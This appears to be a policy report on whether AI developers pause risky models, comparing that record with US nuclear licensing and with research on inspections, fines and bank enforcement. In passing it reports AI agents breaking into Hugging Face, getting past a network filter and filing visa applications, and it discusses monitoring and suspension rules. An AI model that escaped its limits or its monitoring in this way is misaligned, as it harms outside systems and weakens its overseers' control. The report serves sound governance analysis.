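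Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was out of date and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It also pointed out that the newer policy did contain capability thresholds for level 4. But Anthropic had originally also promised detailed tests for early warning signs, which the newer policy left out. The company had disclosed this change, but only in a marked-up copy of the policy.

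The February 2026 revision mattered more. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had already added a similar exception for rivals' releases to its framework in 2025.

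A serious argument for this change is that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the most powerful models may come from companies that take fewer precautions. But the argument does not always hold. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a two-team race, disaster becomes much less likely even if only one team takes full precautions. The case for continuing to race depends on how much more dangerous the rivals are, and each developer has an interest in judging its rivals harshly.

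In 2025, Anthropic did less than it had originally promised. In November 2026, nine months after weakening its pledge to pause, it delayed pretraining, which may have been more than its current policy required. Its published policies are therefore a poor guide to when it will hold a model back. California's law allows a regulator to enforce the policy as written, but the regulator could not have enforced the old pledge once Anthropic had removed it.

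Promises to governments have a mixed record too. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on these commitments, using what they had made public about their conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent.

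These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct, because a company that kept a promise without telling anyone would get no credit. They also do not show that the commitments caused the good behaviour, since a company may promise what it already does. More usefully, the study found that many commitments were too vague for anyone to say what would fulfil them, and that the White House set up no system to monitor the companies or inform the public about their progress.

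### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence deals with part of that problem. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general.) Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* describes four layers of oversight that each company is to set up: controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that reviews their reports.

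According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems. That would address the kind of incident that led OpenAI to pause in August. But none of the four layers requires a company to delay a model when an auditor finds a fault. The internal team is supposed to fix problems, and the company still decides whether to release the model.

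Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its remit also includes keeping America ahead in AI, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, so it is not purely a safety body. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it until about mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

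The Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, inadequate corrective action or "a failure to take responsibility". However, the Force's first official meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of the Force's vice chairs is to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government.

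CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the dates for the Accord's main steps that officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

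The Accord sets no penalty for a company that misses these dates. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal regime. A committee of the company's own board reviews compliance, using reports from an auditor the company hired. The dates still improve on the 2023 commitments, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor.

A breach could have consequences in other ways. Andrew Ferguson, another of the Force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive the public. A developer that falsely claimed to have the promised controls might therefore face legal action, even though the promise was voluntary. The Commerce Department could also use export controls, as it did against Fable 5. No published rule connects the Accord to either power, so companies have to guess how seriously officials would treat a missed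 deadline.

### Caution, legal risk or publicity?

Genuine caution is the simplest explanation for some of the delays. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview before the summer's incidents, when no regulator could have forced it to. Anthropic says it also delayed pretraining without any incident to respond to. Amodei (2026) claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has "at many points" given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission.

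The rest of Anthropic's record is less consistent. Amodei published his first essay calling for slower development on 12 September, and the company released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. In June it had kept Fable 5 on sale after officials raised concerns, because it disagreed with them about the danger. Leaders who care about harm can still underestimate it, especially when the product is their own.

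Fear of lawsuits or regulation fits OpenAI's pauses better. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, the company had to expect questions from European and American authorities, and another attack would have been much harder to excuse. But the incident was also evidence that OpenAI's controls didn't work, so a company concerned only with safety would have paused too. The timing of the pause therefore doesn't distinguish fear of penalties from concern about safety.

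Anthropic also had reason to expect new rules when it announced its delay. Control of Congress was about to shift, and calls for restrictions on AI were growing, as Lotz notes. A company that has already slowed down can help shape a law and will find it easier to obey. Yet Amodei does not seem to be asking for legal protection in return, since he argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that obeying AI legislation should not shield a company from liability.

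Publicity is part of Anthropic's declared strategy. Amodei calls it a "Race to the Top", in which good practices attract staff and customers, pressuring other companies to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which practice made them choose Anthropic. On this account, a delay can be sincere and still benefit the company commercially. The strategy could reduce risk across the industry, but it rewards restraint more when outsiders can see it.

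Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because the company had been listed for only 11 days and many things can move the price of a new share. Anthropic had also already sold its shares, so the announcement could not raise the price it received for them. A company mainly interested in promoting the sale would probably have announced the delay earlier.

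OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for the more ordinary reason that it was not good enough to sell. Businesses do not want to buy an agent that goes beyond its instructions. Such behaviour would also be a danger to others, so safety and profit would both be reasons to delay the model, and OpenAI would not need much concern for the public to do so.

The prospectus raises the question of whether Anthropic will slow down when its rivals do not. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the company would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down on its own. The November delay counts against that prediction. However, he also judged that Anthropic clearly had the best model available with Opus 5.5, and a leading company risks less by delaying than one that is behind. The delay is therefore consistent with Anthropic's February 2026 policy, which makes its willingness to pause depend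 on its lead.

Internal records could help settle the matter. A training schedule from before the delay would show whether pretraining had been due to begin in November, and records of chip use would show whether the company did other capability research instead. Minutes of the decision might mention test results, lawyers' advice or the effect on recruitment. Embedded evaluators could read such records if they had the same access as employees. Mowshowitz reports that developers have not fully granted this access, partly to protect trade secrets.

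Pauses after private incidents would be better evidence of a company's motives than pauses after public ones. If a company often stops training after a failure outsiders don't know about, and before deciding whether to disclose it, fear of bad publicity is a less likely motive. OpenAI's response on 20 September comes closest to this, since the company stopped the affected run before telling the public what had happened. But it was already under close scrutiny and may have expected the incident to come out.

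Anthropic is due to decide in January whether to begin pretraining or extend the delay. Amodei has said the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety. An extension would be strong evidence of caution if a rival had released a better model in the meantime, because Anthropic would then give up more by waiting than it did in November. If pretraining begins on schedule, outsiders will be able to judge the decision only if Anthropic publishes the standard its safety work had to meet.

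## What does nuclear licensing show about orders and commercial pressure?

In January Anthropic will decide for itself whether its safety work has gone far enough to begin pretraining. The operator of an American nuclear reactor faces a similar conflict between caution and income, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. But the operator's licence sets conditions under which it must shut the reactor down, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that issues the licence, can order the plant closed if the operator does not comply. The NRC has rarely used that power, and in the best-known case it drafted a shutdown order but did not issue it.

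### What a reactor licence requires

The NRC licenses a reactor for 40 years at first and can extend the licence by 20. Each licence comes with technical specifications, which set limits on things like temperature and leaks and list the safety equipment that must be in working order. If a backup pump fails, for example, the operator typically has a fixed time to repair it and must shut the reactor down if the repair takes longer. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, one specification prohibited running the reactor with any leak through the pressure boundary, meaning the vessel, pipes and fittings that hold the hot cooling water.

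Under these rules, an engineer who finds a leak does not have to prove that it will cause an accident, and a manager cannot lawfully ignore the leak to keep selling electricity.

*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes how the NRC checks compliance. The agency keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant and sends specialists from its regional offices and headquarters to help. The inspectors cannot look at everything, since a plant's own staff write several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention, so they concentrate on the equipment that matters most for public safety. Operators must also give the NRC complete and accurate information.

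The NRC can respond to a serious breach with an order that modifies, suspends or revokes the licence, under section 2.202 of its rules. In a confirmatory order, the operator agrees to a set of conditions and the NRC makes them legally binding. The operator's agreement can make little difference. Before the Davis-Besse plant restarted in 2004, the NRC said it would impose its conditions whether or not the company agreed, and would not allow a restart until they were in force (NRC, 2004).

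The NRC's weaker measures include fines, of up to $120,000 per violation per day in 2004, and bulletins, which only require operators to answer questions. GAO counted only one order to shut down an operating plant in the NRC's first 28 years. Such orders may have been rare because operators closed unsafe reactors themselves, knowing an order would follow, or because the NRC was reluctant to act, and both happened to some extent at Davis-Besse.

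### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

In the spring of 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks running around several nozzles, the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If such a crack went all the way round, the pressure inside could shoot the nozzle out of the lid and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC issued a bulletin asking the operators of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December, which required shutting the reactors down, or to explain why they could safely wait.

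All but two operators of the highly susceptible reactors agreed to the date. One asked for about two more weeks, and the NRC allowed it because that operator's reactor had already been shut for a month in the autumn. The other, FirstEnergy, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for the refuelling stop it had planned for the end of March 2002.

NRC staff had good reason to suspect a leak at Davis-Besse. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks, and a FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably did too. In September the staff concluded that the plant met only one of the five safety principles they were applying. They drafted an order that would have closed the plant by the end of December, and on 21 November the agency's senior staff sent it to the commissioners.

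About a week later, NRC officials told FirstEnergy about the order and asked if the company could do anything to persuade them not to issue it. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February. Until then it would run the reactor seven degrees Fahrenheit cooler and keep a designated operator ready to start the emergency cooling. The NRC accepted within days. One NRC official told GAO that the measures were "window dressing", because such a small drop in temperature would hardly slow the cracks. NRC staff thought the operator would make a real difference, but learned after the decision that FirstEnergy had planned to give the job to someone with other duties.

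FirstEnergy's original plan is on record, so the threat's effect can be measured. The threat brought the shutdown forward by about six weeks from the date the company wanted, but the negotiated date was still nearly seven weeks later than the NRC had asked for.

When workers inspected the lid, they found three cracked nozzles and about 900 pounds of boric acid, which operators add to the cooling water to control the nuclear reaction. Acid from the leaking water had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple through the six-inch steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held the water in. The lining was not designed to withstand the pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

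### A risk limit that did not bind

The NRC had calculated the danger of waiting. It put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year. It then used FirstEnergy's own estimate that such an accident would damage the core 1 time in 370. Multiplying the two gives

1/50 × 1/370 ≈ 1/18,500

per year. By comparison, the plant's baseline risk of core damage, which the NRC required the industry to estimate for every reactor, was between 1 in 25,000 and 1 in 15,150 per year, so the nozzles roughly doubled it. The agency's guidance said it would generally reject a change to a licence that added more than 1 in 100,000 per year. The estimate was over five times that limit.

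The NRC estimated the risk from the seven weeks of extra operation at about 1 in 200,000, although spreading the yearly figure evenly over that period gives closer to 1 in 140,000. The NRC's guidance on relaxing technical specifications suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million. NRC officials told GAO that the risk was acceptable because it was temporary and because they had allowed much higher risks at other plants.

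GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, thought even this estimate was too low because it left out corrosion. They also criticised the NRC for not calculating the margin of error, which they believed was large enough to make the estimate's value doubtful. The guidance did not specify how much weight officials should give the estimate. Some relied on it heavily, while one told GAO he had ignored it. A numerical limit does little to restrain officials if they can set it aside without recording why.

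### Whose interests decided the date?

In December 2002 the NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. One of the agency's official goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on operators. The Inspector General also found that officials had informally begun to demand absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

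In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, NRC chairman Meserve (2003) rejected most of this on behalf of the whole Commission. He replied that the expert staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern that ruled out running the plant until February. The bulletin had always allowed operators to argue for a later date. The cracks workers found were of the size and type the staff had predicted, and none was an immediate hazard. Nobody at the agency had known about the corrosion, so Meserve thought it unfair to judge the decision by it.

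He was right that the staff's forecast of the cracks proved accurate, but the staff seem to have agreed less than his memo suggests. According to GAO, some were worried about letting the plant keep running, although none told managers that the cracks were likely to be bad enough to eject a nozzle. GAO could neither confirm nor refute the Inspector General's finding about money, because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision. The NRC took a year to send FirstEnergy a written explanation. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented their reasons sooner.

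The dispute over how much proof the NRC needed matters more for other regulators. NRC staff believed they could not order a shutdown for a leak unless they knew there was one, and they could not know without shutting the reactor down to look, which GAO called a Catch-22. Meserve answered that the legal basis for the draft order was a loss of reasonable assurance that the plant was safe, which did not require absolute proof. The official in charge of reactor regulation reportedly told the Inspector General that he had never meant to issue the order because he lacked grounds for it. Meserve wrote that no senior colleague remembered him expressing such doubts and that the agency would certainly have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified a later date. If the official's account is correct, the order was a bluff that still led FirstEnergy to shut down six weeks earlier than it had planned.

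FirstEnergy had also misled the agency. In five letters to the NRC that autumn, it argued that past inspections showed the plant could safely run until February or March. According to the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), the company later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to get the delay. *EA-05-071* (2005), the letter that imposed the NRC's fine, says the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the leak.

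### What the delay cost the company

The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in April 2005, including $5 million for running the Davis-Besse reactor with a leak. NRC's *$5,450,000 Fine for Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Violations* (2005) called this the largest single fine the agency had ever proposed. The law would have allowed about $75 million for the leak alone. The agency chose a much smaller fine because it wanted to deter rather than punish, and because the long closure had already cost the company a great deal. FENOC, FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary, paid without a challenge but declined to address the claim that it had broken the rules wilfully.

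In January 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay another $28 million to avoid prosecution, including $4.3 million for community projects. The Justice Department said the financial penalty reflected the revenue the company had gained by misleading the NRC and delaying the inspection. If the other $23.7 million roughly equals that revenue, the company earned about $500,000 for each day of delay, four times the maximum daily fine for a violation. The two penalties together came to $33.5 million, so a company that cared only about money would have found the delay worthwhile unless it thought the chance of paying both was above 70 per cent.

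ISHN's *NRC seeks $5.45 million fine* put the cost of the two-year outage at $600 million, or an average of $25 million a month. On these figures, each month of closure cost FirstEnergy about as much as it had gained from the whole delay.

Most of that cost probably came from earlier neglect. The hole had likely been growing for several years, so the lid would have needed replacing even if the plant had shut in December. FirstEnergy later commissioned a study that found the hole could have formed in as little as a few weeks, which would make the delay look much more dangerous. But the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had ordered the study for an arbitration with its insurer, so the company had a stake in the result.

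A large potential loss does not make a company careful about a danger it underestimates. FirstEnergy did not look after the lid, even though neglecting it could cost $600 million. Staff did not finish cleaning off the acid during the 2000 refuelling stop because the restart schedule limited the work. For more than a decade, the company had also put off a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect, mainly because of its cost. Its managers presumably did not believe that these small savings could lead to a two-year closure.

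French regulators handled the same problem differently, requiring operators to inspect the nozzles thoroughly at every refuelling stop, and more often once there was any sign of cracking. The extra inspections cost so much that operators found it cheaper to replace the lids. The rule changed what the companies invested in without anyone having to know the exact probability of an accident.

### Inspectors on site and conditions for restart

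The NRC's resident inspectors had seen some of the warning signs at Davis-Besse, including acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it. They did not realise what these signs could mean, and did not fully report them to colleagues who might have understood them. The agency also carried out fewer inspections because it had rated FirstEnergy a good performer. An assessor inside an AI company could have full access to the evidence and still fail in the same way if they lacked the specialist knowledge to recognise it or a route to someone who could act on it.

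The NRC had much more influence after the plant closed. On 13 March 2002 it sent FirstEnergy a confirmatory action letter listing what the company was expected to do, including getting the agency's approval before a restart (NRC, 2002). FirstEnergy had blamed management failures for the corrosion, so the NRC's panel made the company assess its own safety culture as well as repair the reactor. In February 2004 the agency still doubted that the improvements would last, which helped delay the restart.

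The NRC gave the plant permission to restart on 8 March 2004 and issued an order that took effect immediately. The restart letter (NRC, 2004) required annual independent assessments of operations, engineering, corrective action and safety culture for five years. The agency's staff eventually determined that the company had met the terms, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The letter and the order shifted the burden of proof from NRC staff to FirstEnergy. In the autumn of 2001 the staff had to show why the reactor should stop, and the Inspector General found that they struggled to explain why 31 December was any safer than 1 January. After March 2002 FirstEnergy had to show why the reactor should restart, and it paid for every month it could not.

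Prosecutors and the NRC also pursued individuals. One former employee received four months of home confinement and three years' probation for misleading the agency, according to the Department of Justice's *Former FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company Employee Sentenced for Lying* (2008). Fox News' *Record fine mulled for Ohio nuke plant* reports that the NRC banned an engineer from the industry for five years. Personal penalties may deter false reports better than a company fine, since the employee who signs a false report does not receive the revenue it protects. In this case, though, the penalties fell on engineers, not the executives who set the schedule.

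### Orders that the NRC did issue

The one plant the NRC had ordered to shut down was Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. On 24 March 1987 the NRC received information that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. It confirmed that this had gone on for at least five months, and on 31 March it gave the owner, Philadelphia Electric, 36 hours to shut down the reactor that was running. The second reactor was already off for refuelling. The order also cited management's pattern of failing to fix problems the agency had pointed out, according to the transcript of a meeting at the NRC.

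Earlier penalties had not ended that pattern. GAO's 1989 report on Peach Bottom, *Nuclear Regulation*, found that the NRC had issued eight notices of violation there between 1970 and 1987, and that the owner had paid $485,000 in penalties. After the order, the plant stayed closed for two years. Philadelphia Electric found that its maintenance backlog was larger than it had thought, and cut the backlog significantly. The NRC also fined the company $1.25 million, then a record, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 individual operators (*A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*, Los Angeles Times). The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant reopen in April 1989.

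This is fairly strong evidence, though from only one plant, that a closure can achieve what small fines do not. The NRC acted within a week because people had seen the operators asleep. At Davis-Besse, the evidence was under the insulation on the reactor lid, and the agency spent four months discussing whether it existed. An order to stop is easiest to use when anyone can see the fault, but the worst faults may be harder to see.

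Two decades later, staff were sleeping at Peach Bottom again, this time security guards. The NRC recorded a low-level finding in February 2008 but did not close the plant or fine its new owner, Exelon. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* attributes the difference to managers, who in 1987 had known about the sleeping and tolerated it. So in 1987 the agency was punishing management's attitude as much as the sleeping itself.

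In 1996 the NRC ordered independent oversight of how the owner of the Millstone plant in Connecticut handled safety concerns raised by employees. In 1997 it fined the owner $2.1 million, its largest fine until Davis-Besse. Such an order protects the people most likely to know about a hidden fault. It might have helped at Davis-Besse, where the NRC later found weaknesses in the programme meant to let workers raise concerns without fear.

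After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, in which a tsunami knocked out the power that kept reactors cool, the NRC ordered improvements across the American industry, including preparations for a long loss of power. It did so without alleging that any owner had broken a rule. The orders applied to competing plants at the same time, so no owner could gain by holding out for a cheaper standard. Lochbaum (2014), in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, reported that owners were spending millions of dollars to correct weaknesses the disaster had revealed. However, the orders came after an accident, when political resistance to such spending was at its lowest.

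### Did profit make plants less safe?

If commercial pressure erodes safety, plants should become more dangerous when their owners have more to gain from running them. American electricity reforms provided a test. From the late 1990s, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which sold power at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2011) reports that some policymakers feared profit-maximizing owners would ignore safety, while others expected the new owners to manage reactors better and work hard to avoid expensive shutdowns.

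The published version of the study used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the plants that were sold with the change at those that were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incidents fell from ten a year to six at the plants that were sold and from ten to eight at the others. The estimated effect of the sale would be two fewer incidents a year, because the other two would probably have disappeared anyway. Using several measures of safety, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales and the end of price regulation, while the plants also generated more electricity. Hausman (2014), in *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, a summary for a general audience, concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and may have improved.

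She attributes the result to the cost of a shutdown. An owner that sells power at market prices loses income whenever its reactor stops, so its managers have a reason to prevent incidents that would shut it down. This is evidence against the view that profit and safety always conflict. It doesn't show that profit can replace a regulator, because every plant in the study, sold or not, still had an NRC licence and resident inspectors. Incidents were so expensive partly because the NRC could keep the reactor closed afterwards.

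The measures also capture only events that happen often enough to count, whereas the main worry is a meltdown, which might never occur in such a sample even if the risk had doubled. Davis-Besse could have looked like a well-run plant by such measures in 2001. Some counts also depend on what operators choose to report. Bizet (2017) studied safety events at French nuclear stations and found that local monitoring made managers follow the reporting rules more closely without making them take more care. A change in the number of recorded events can therefore reflect a change in reporting rather than in safety. A sale usually brought a new management team as well as a new incentive, which makes their effects hard to separate. Hausman herself noted that some plants in the ageing fleet might face problems with long-run profitability, and an owner that expects to close a reactor soon has less to lose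 from wearing it out.

### The case against nuclear regulation

Critics of the NRC argue that it makes nuclear power too expensive and too slow to build. In 2004, fees from operators and other users of nuclear material covered about $546 million of the agency's $626 million budget. Safety upgrades cost much more. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer who usually criticised the industry for being too lax about safety, recalled that the owner of two reactors at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania had spent about $100 million on a fifth emergency generator. If such costs lead utilities to burn coal instead, the air pollution may kill more people than the extra equipment saves.

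The critics also claim that the rules discourage safer designs. The NRC developed its requirements around large reactors cooled by water under high pressure. A company whose design uses no high-pressure water must either meet rules meant for a danger its design avoids or persuade the agency to exempt it, and pay for the time this takes. Officials have little incentive to hurry, since the public will blame them for an accident but not for a reactor that nobody built.

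One reply is that a new design can also fail in new ways, and the NRC has less experience to judge it by. Another is that the NRC, which critics accuse of excessive caution, let the Davis-Besse reactor run at several times the agency's own risk limit to suit the operator's schedule. The NRC can be both too cautious and too lenient, because a new reactor cannot run until the agency approves it, while an existing one keeps running until the agency acts to stop it. Doubt can therefore delay a safer new reactor while an ageing one stays in operation. The remedy would be quicker decisions on new designs and a firmer rule about when to close old reactors, rather than a weaker standard for both.

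The recent reforms focus on speed. In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The agency continued essential work on the activities specified in the order when a lapse in federal funding halted its normal operations, according to a notice on its *News and Correspondence for 2005* page.

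A deadline for the regulator cuts the cost of delay, but it also puts pressure on officials who have doubts they cannot yet prove, like the staff working on Davis-Besse in November 2001. If the reforms make officials give way more often, this will show in individual decisions long before it shows in accident figures. The semi-annual report of the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) already lists an investigation into an allegation that an amendment to a plant's technical specifications departed from the agency's goal for core damage frequency. The allegation concerns the same kind of limit that the NRC set aside at Davis-Besse, but it proves nothing about the reforms.

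### What carries over to AI

The most useful feature of nuclear licensing for AI is the technical specification. A regulator and a developer could agree in advance that the developer must suspend a model if, for example, the model gets out of its test environment or its monitoring system stops working. Nobody would then have to prove in the middle of a commercial launch that a catastrophe was likely. In September OpenAI chose to stop a training run after an agent got past a network filter. Under such a licence, it would have had to stop and get permission before restarting. Some proposals for licensing AI developers include such conditions.

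The duty to give complete and accurate information would transfer to AI just as easily, and it would matter more there because so much of the evidence about a model comes from tests the developer runs itself.

The calculation of risk would be much harder to copy for AI. Nuclear engineers broadly agree on how a reactor can fail, so they can estimate the chance of each step and argue about the numbers. Even so, they missed corrosion, a danger the NRC had known about since at least 1979. There is no agreed list of the ways an AI model could cause a disaster, let alone a yearly frequency for each. A limit like 1 in 100,000 would therefore mean little, and a regulator would have to rely on tests for particular abilities and faults.

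A regulator could place inspectors at every frontier developer, since there are far fewer of them than the 65 locations that had American reactors in 2004. Verifying that a model had been suspended would be harder than verifying a reactor closure. A closed reactor stays where it is, and it is obvious when one is generating electricity, but a developer could still use a suspended model in its own research, or someone could run a stolen copy.

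Reactors also change slowly. Davis-Besse ran on the same design for decades and was still worth reopening after two years. AI developers earn most of their money from their newest models, as Anthropic's prospectus showed, so a two-year suspension would amount to a permanent ban on the model. AI developers also fear that competitors would gain a lasting technical lead during a suspension, whereas other power stations could supply FirstEnergy's customers without gaining one. A long suspension would therefore frighten AI companies more than it frightened nuclear operators. For the same reason, a regulator would find it harder to impose one, and developers might doubt that it ever would. Suspensions of days or weeks, with clear conditions for ending them, would be more credible.

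## Do inspections, fines, approval gates and growth caps work in other industries?

The NRC has ordered so few reactors to shut down that nobody can estimate the average effect of a shutdown order. Workplace inspectors, bank supervisors and drug regulators deal with thousands of companies, and sometimes a lottery or an arbitrary threshold decides which ones they act against. Researchers can then compare companies that were alike until the regulator stepped in. These comparisons are better evidence of what companies would have done without being forced than anything in the AI or nuclear record.

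### Random inspections

Between 1996 and 2006, California safety inspectors randomly chose some workplaces in high-injury industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared changes in workers' compensation claims at 409 of these workplaces with changes at 409 that had no random inspection, matched by industry and region.

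After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9.5 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of claims fell by 26 per cent. Because costs fell more than the number of injuries, the remaining injuries were probably less severe on average. The researchers found no effect on the businesses' employment, payroll, sales, credit ratings or survival. With a sample of 818 firms, they would probably have detected a large loss of jobs but could have missed a small one.

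The U.S. Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which inspectors had drawn their random sample, so they built a comparison group from uninspected firms. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip randomly selected firms. If the firms they skipped were unusually safe or dangerous, the two groups would differ for reasons other than the inspection, although their injury trends had been similar beforehand.

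The same team later studied a true lottery, which the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had used to choose workplaces for inspection from among those with two to four times the national injury rate. The trial covered 13,251 workplaces, and the researchers registered their analysis plan publicly, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work. Workplaces chosen by the lottery had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, averaged over the year of inspection and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80 per cent of the chosen workplaces, so the reduction at those they visited was about 4 per cent, or 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection.

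This result narrowly missed statistical significance. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5 per cent. The true effect may be somewhat larger than 4 per cent, because inspectors also visited 24 per cent of the workplaces that were not chosen within three years.

The two studies covered different workplaces and counted different injuries, so both could be right. But the larger trial had the better design, and it suggests that an inspection prevents a few per cent of serious injuries rather than a tenth. Levine (2012) had told a House committee that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, a claim based on the earlier, larger estimate. Even the smaller effect looks worthwhile, since an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, or $4,250 for each serious injury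 avoided.

Both studies measure the effect of one more inspection in a country where every employer already knows an inspector might come. If that possibility makes all employers more careful, uninspected firms are safer too, and comparing them with inspected firms misses this benefit. It could be the larger part of the total benefit, because deterrence works on companies the regulator never visits.

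### Fines and publicity

A fine usually brings bad publicity, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed a company's behaviour. A 2009 OSHA policy happened to separate them. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the agency began sending a press release to local media and trade publications whenever a company's fine reached $40,000. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first would get this publicity.

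Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this threshold to study how other workplaces reacted to a press release. They complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. Duke University, where Johnson works, put the improvement in compliance at 73 per cent. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release did. Fines just above and below the threshold were almost the same, so the difference reflects the publicity.

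The evidence suggested that employers mainly feared costly responses from their own workers. According to an American Economic Association article on the research, weaker unions and struggling local newspapers could reduce the effect.

The study is precise, but it covers only penalties close to $40,000. It does not measure how much a $40,000 fine deters without publicity, or what a fine of $1 billion would do. The method would also fail if well-advised companies could bargain their fines down to just below the threshold, because the companies on each side would no longer be comparable.

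AI researchers are scarce and can easily change employers, so AI developers have at least as much reason to fear their staff's reaction. But publicity from a regulator adds little when an incident is already worldwide news, as the attack on Hugging Face was. It would matter more for incidents a company had kept private. California's annual summary of incident reports will omit companies' names, so it will largely lack this effect.

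### Enforcement orders on banks

When a bank takes dangerous risks, its supervisor can issue a formal order that legally requires it to stop. In *Formal Enforcement Actions and Bank Behavior*, Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas studied orders issued from 2000 to 2010 that concerned the core of a bank's financial safety. Banks that received one reduced their risk-weighted assets, a measure of loans and investments that counts risky ones more heavily, and had a smaller share of loans in default. They did not increase their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. The effects were weaker after the financial crisis.

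An earlier draft, *Enforcement actions and bank behavior* (Delis, Staikouras and Tsoumas, 2013), also found that banks cut their risk-weighted assets, but that their risk of insolvency rose and their returns became more volatile. The draft suggested that the orders might have come too late. If that finding is right, the banks looked safer on a measure supervisors use to track risk while becoming more likely to fail.

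It is hard to know how much of either change the orders caused, because supervisors issue orders to banks that are already in trouble. A bank with mounting losses may cut its lending without any order, or fail despite one. Comparing a bank under an order with a healthy bank therefore mixes the effects of the order with those of the trouble.

Evidence from Italy is less encouraging. *Bank Stability and Enforcement Actions in Banking* (Caiazza, Cotugno and colleagues) examined 302 sanctions against bank directors and managers between 2005 and 2012. The banks did not change their conduct in the first year after the sanctions, and their stability did not improve. Because the sanctions fell on individuals, they may have given the banks themselves less reason to change.

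Studies of formal orders also leave out most of what bank supervisors do. Fissel, Jacewitz and colleagues (2018) note in *Supervisory Discipline and Bank Capital Management* that informal actions are much more common. A bank that fixes its problems after a private warning never receives a formal order, so these studies mostly cover cases where milder pressure failed.

Some banks may avoid orders by lobbying. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a summary of research by Thomas Lambert, reports that banks that lobby take more risk and are less likely to face enforcement. Lambert thought preferential treatment best explained this, but he could not rule out that lobbying also gives supervisors useful information.

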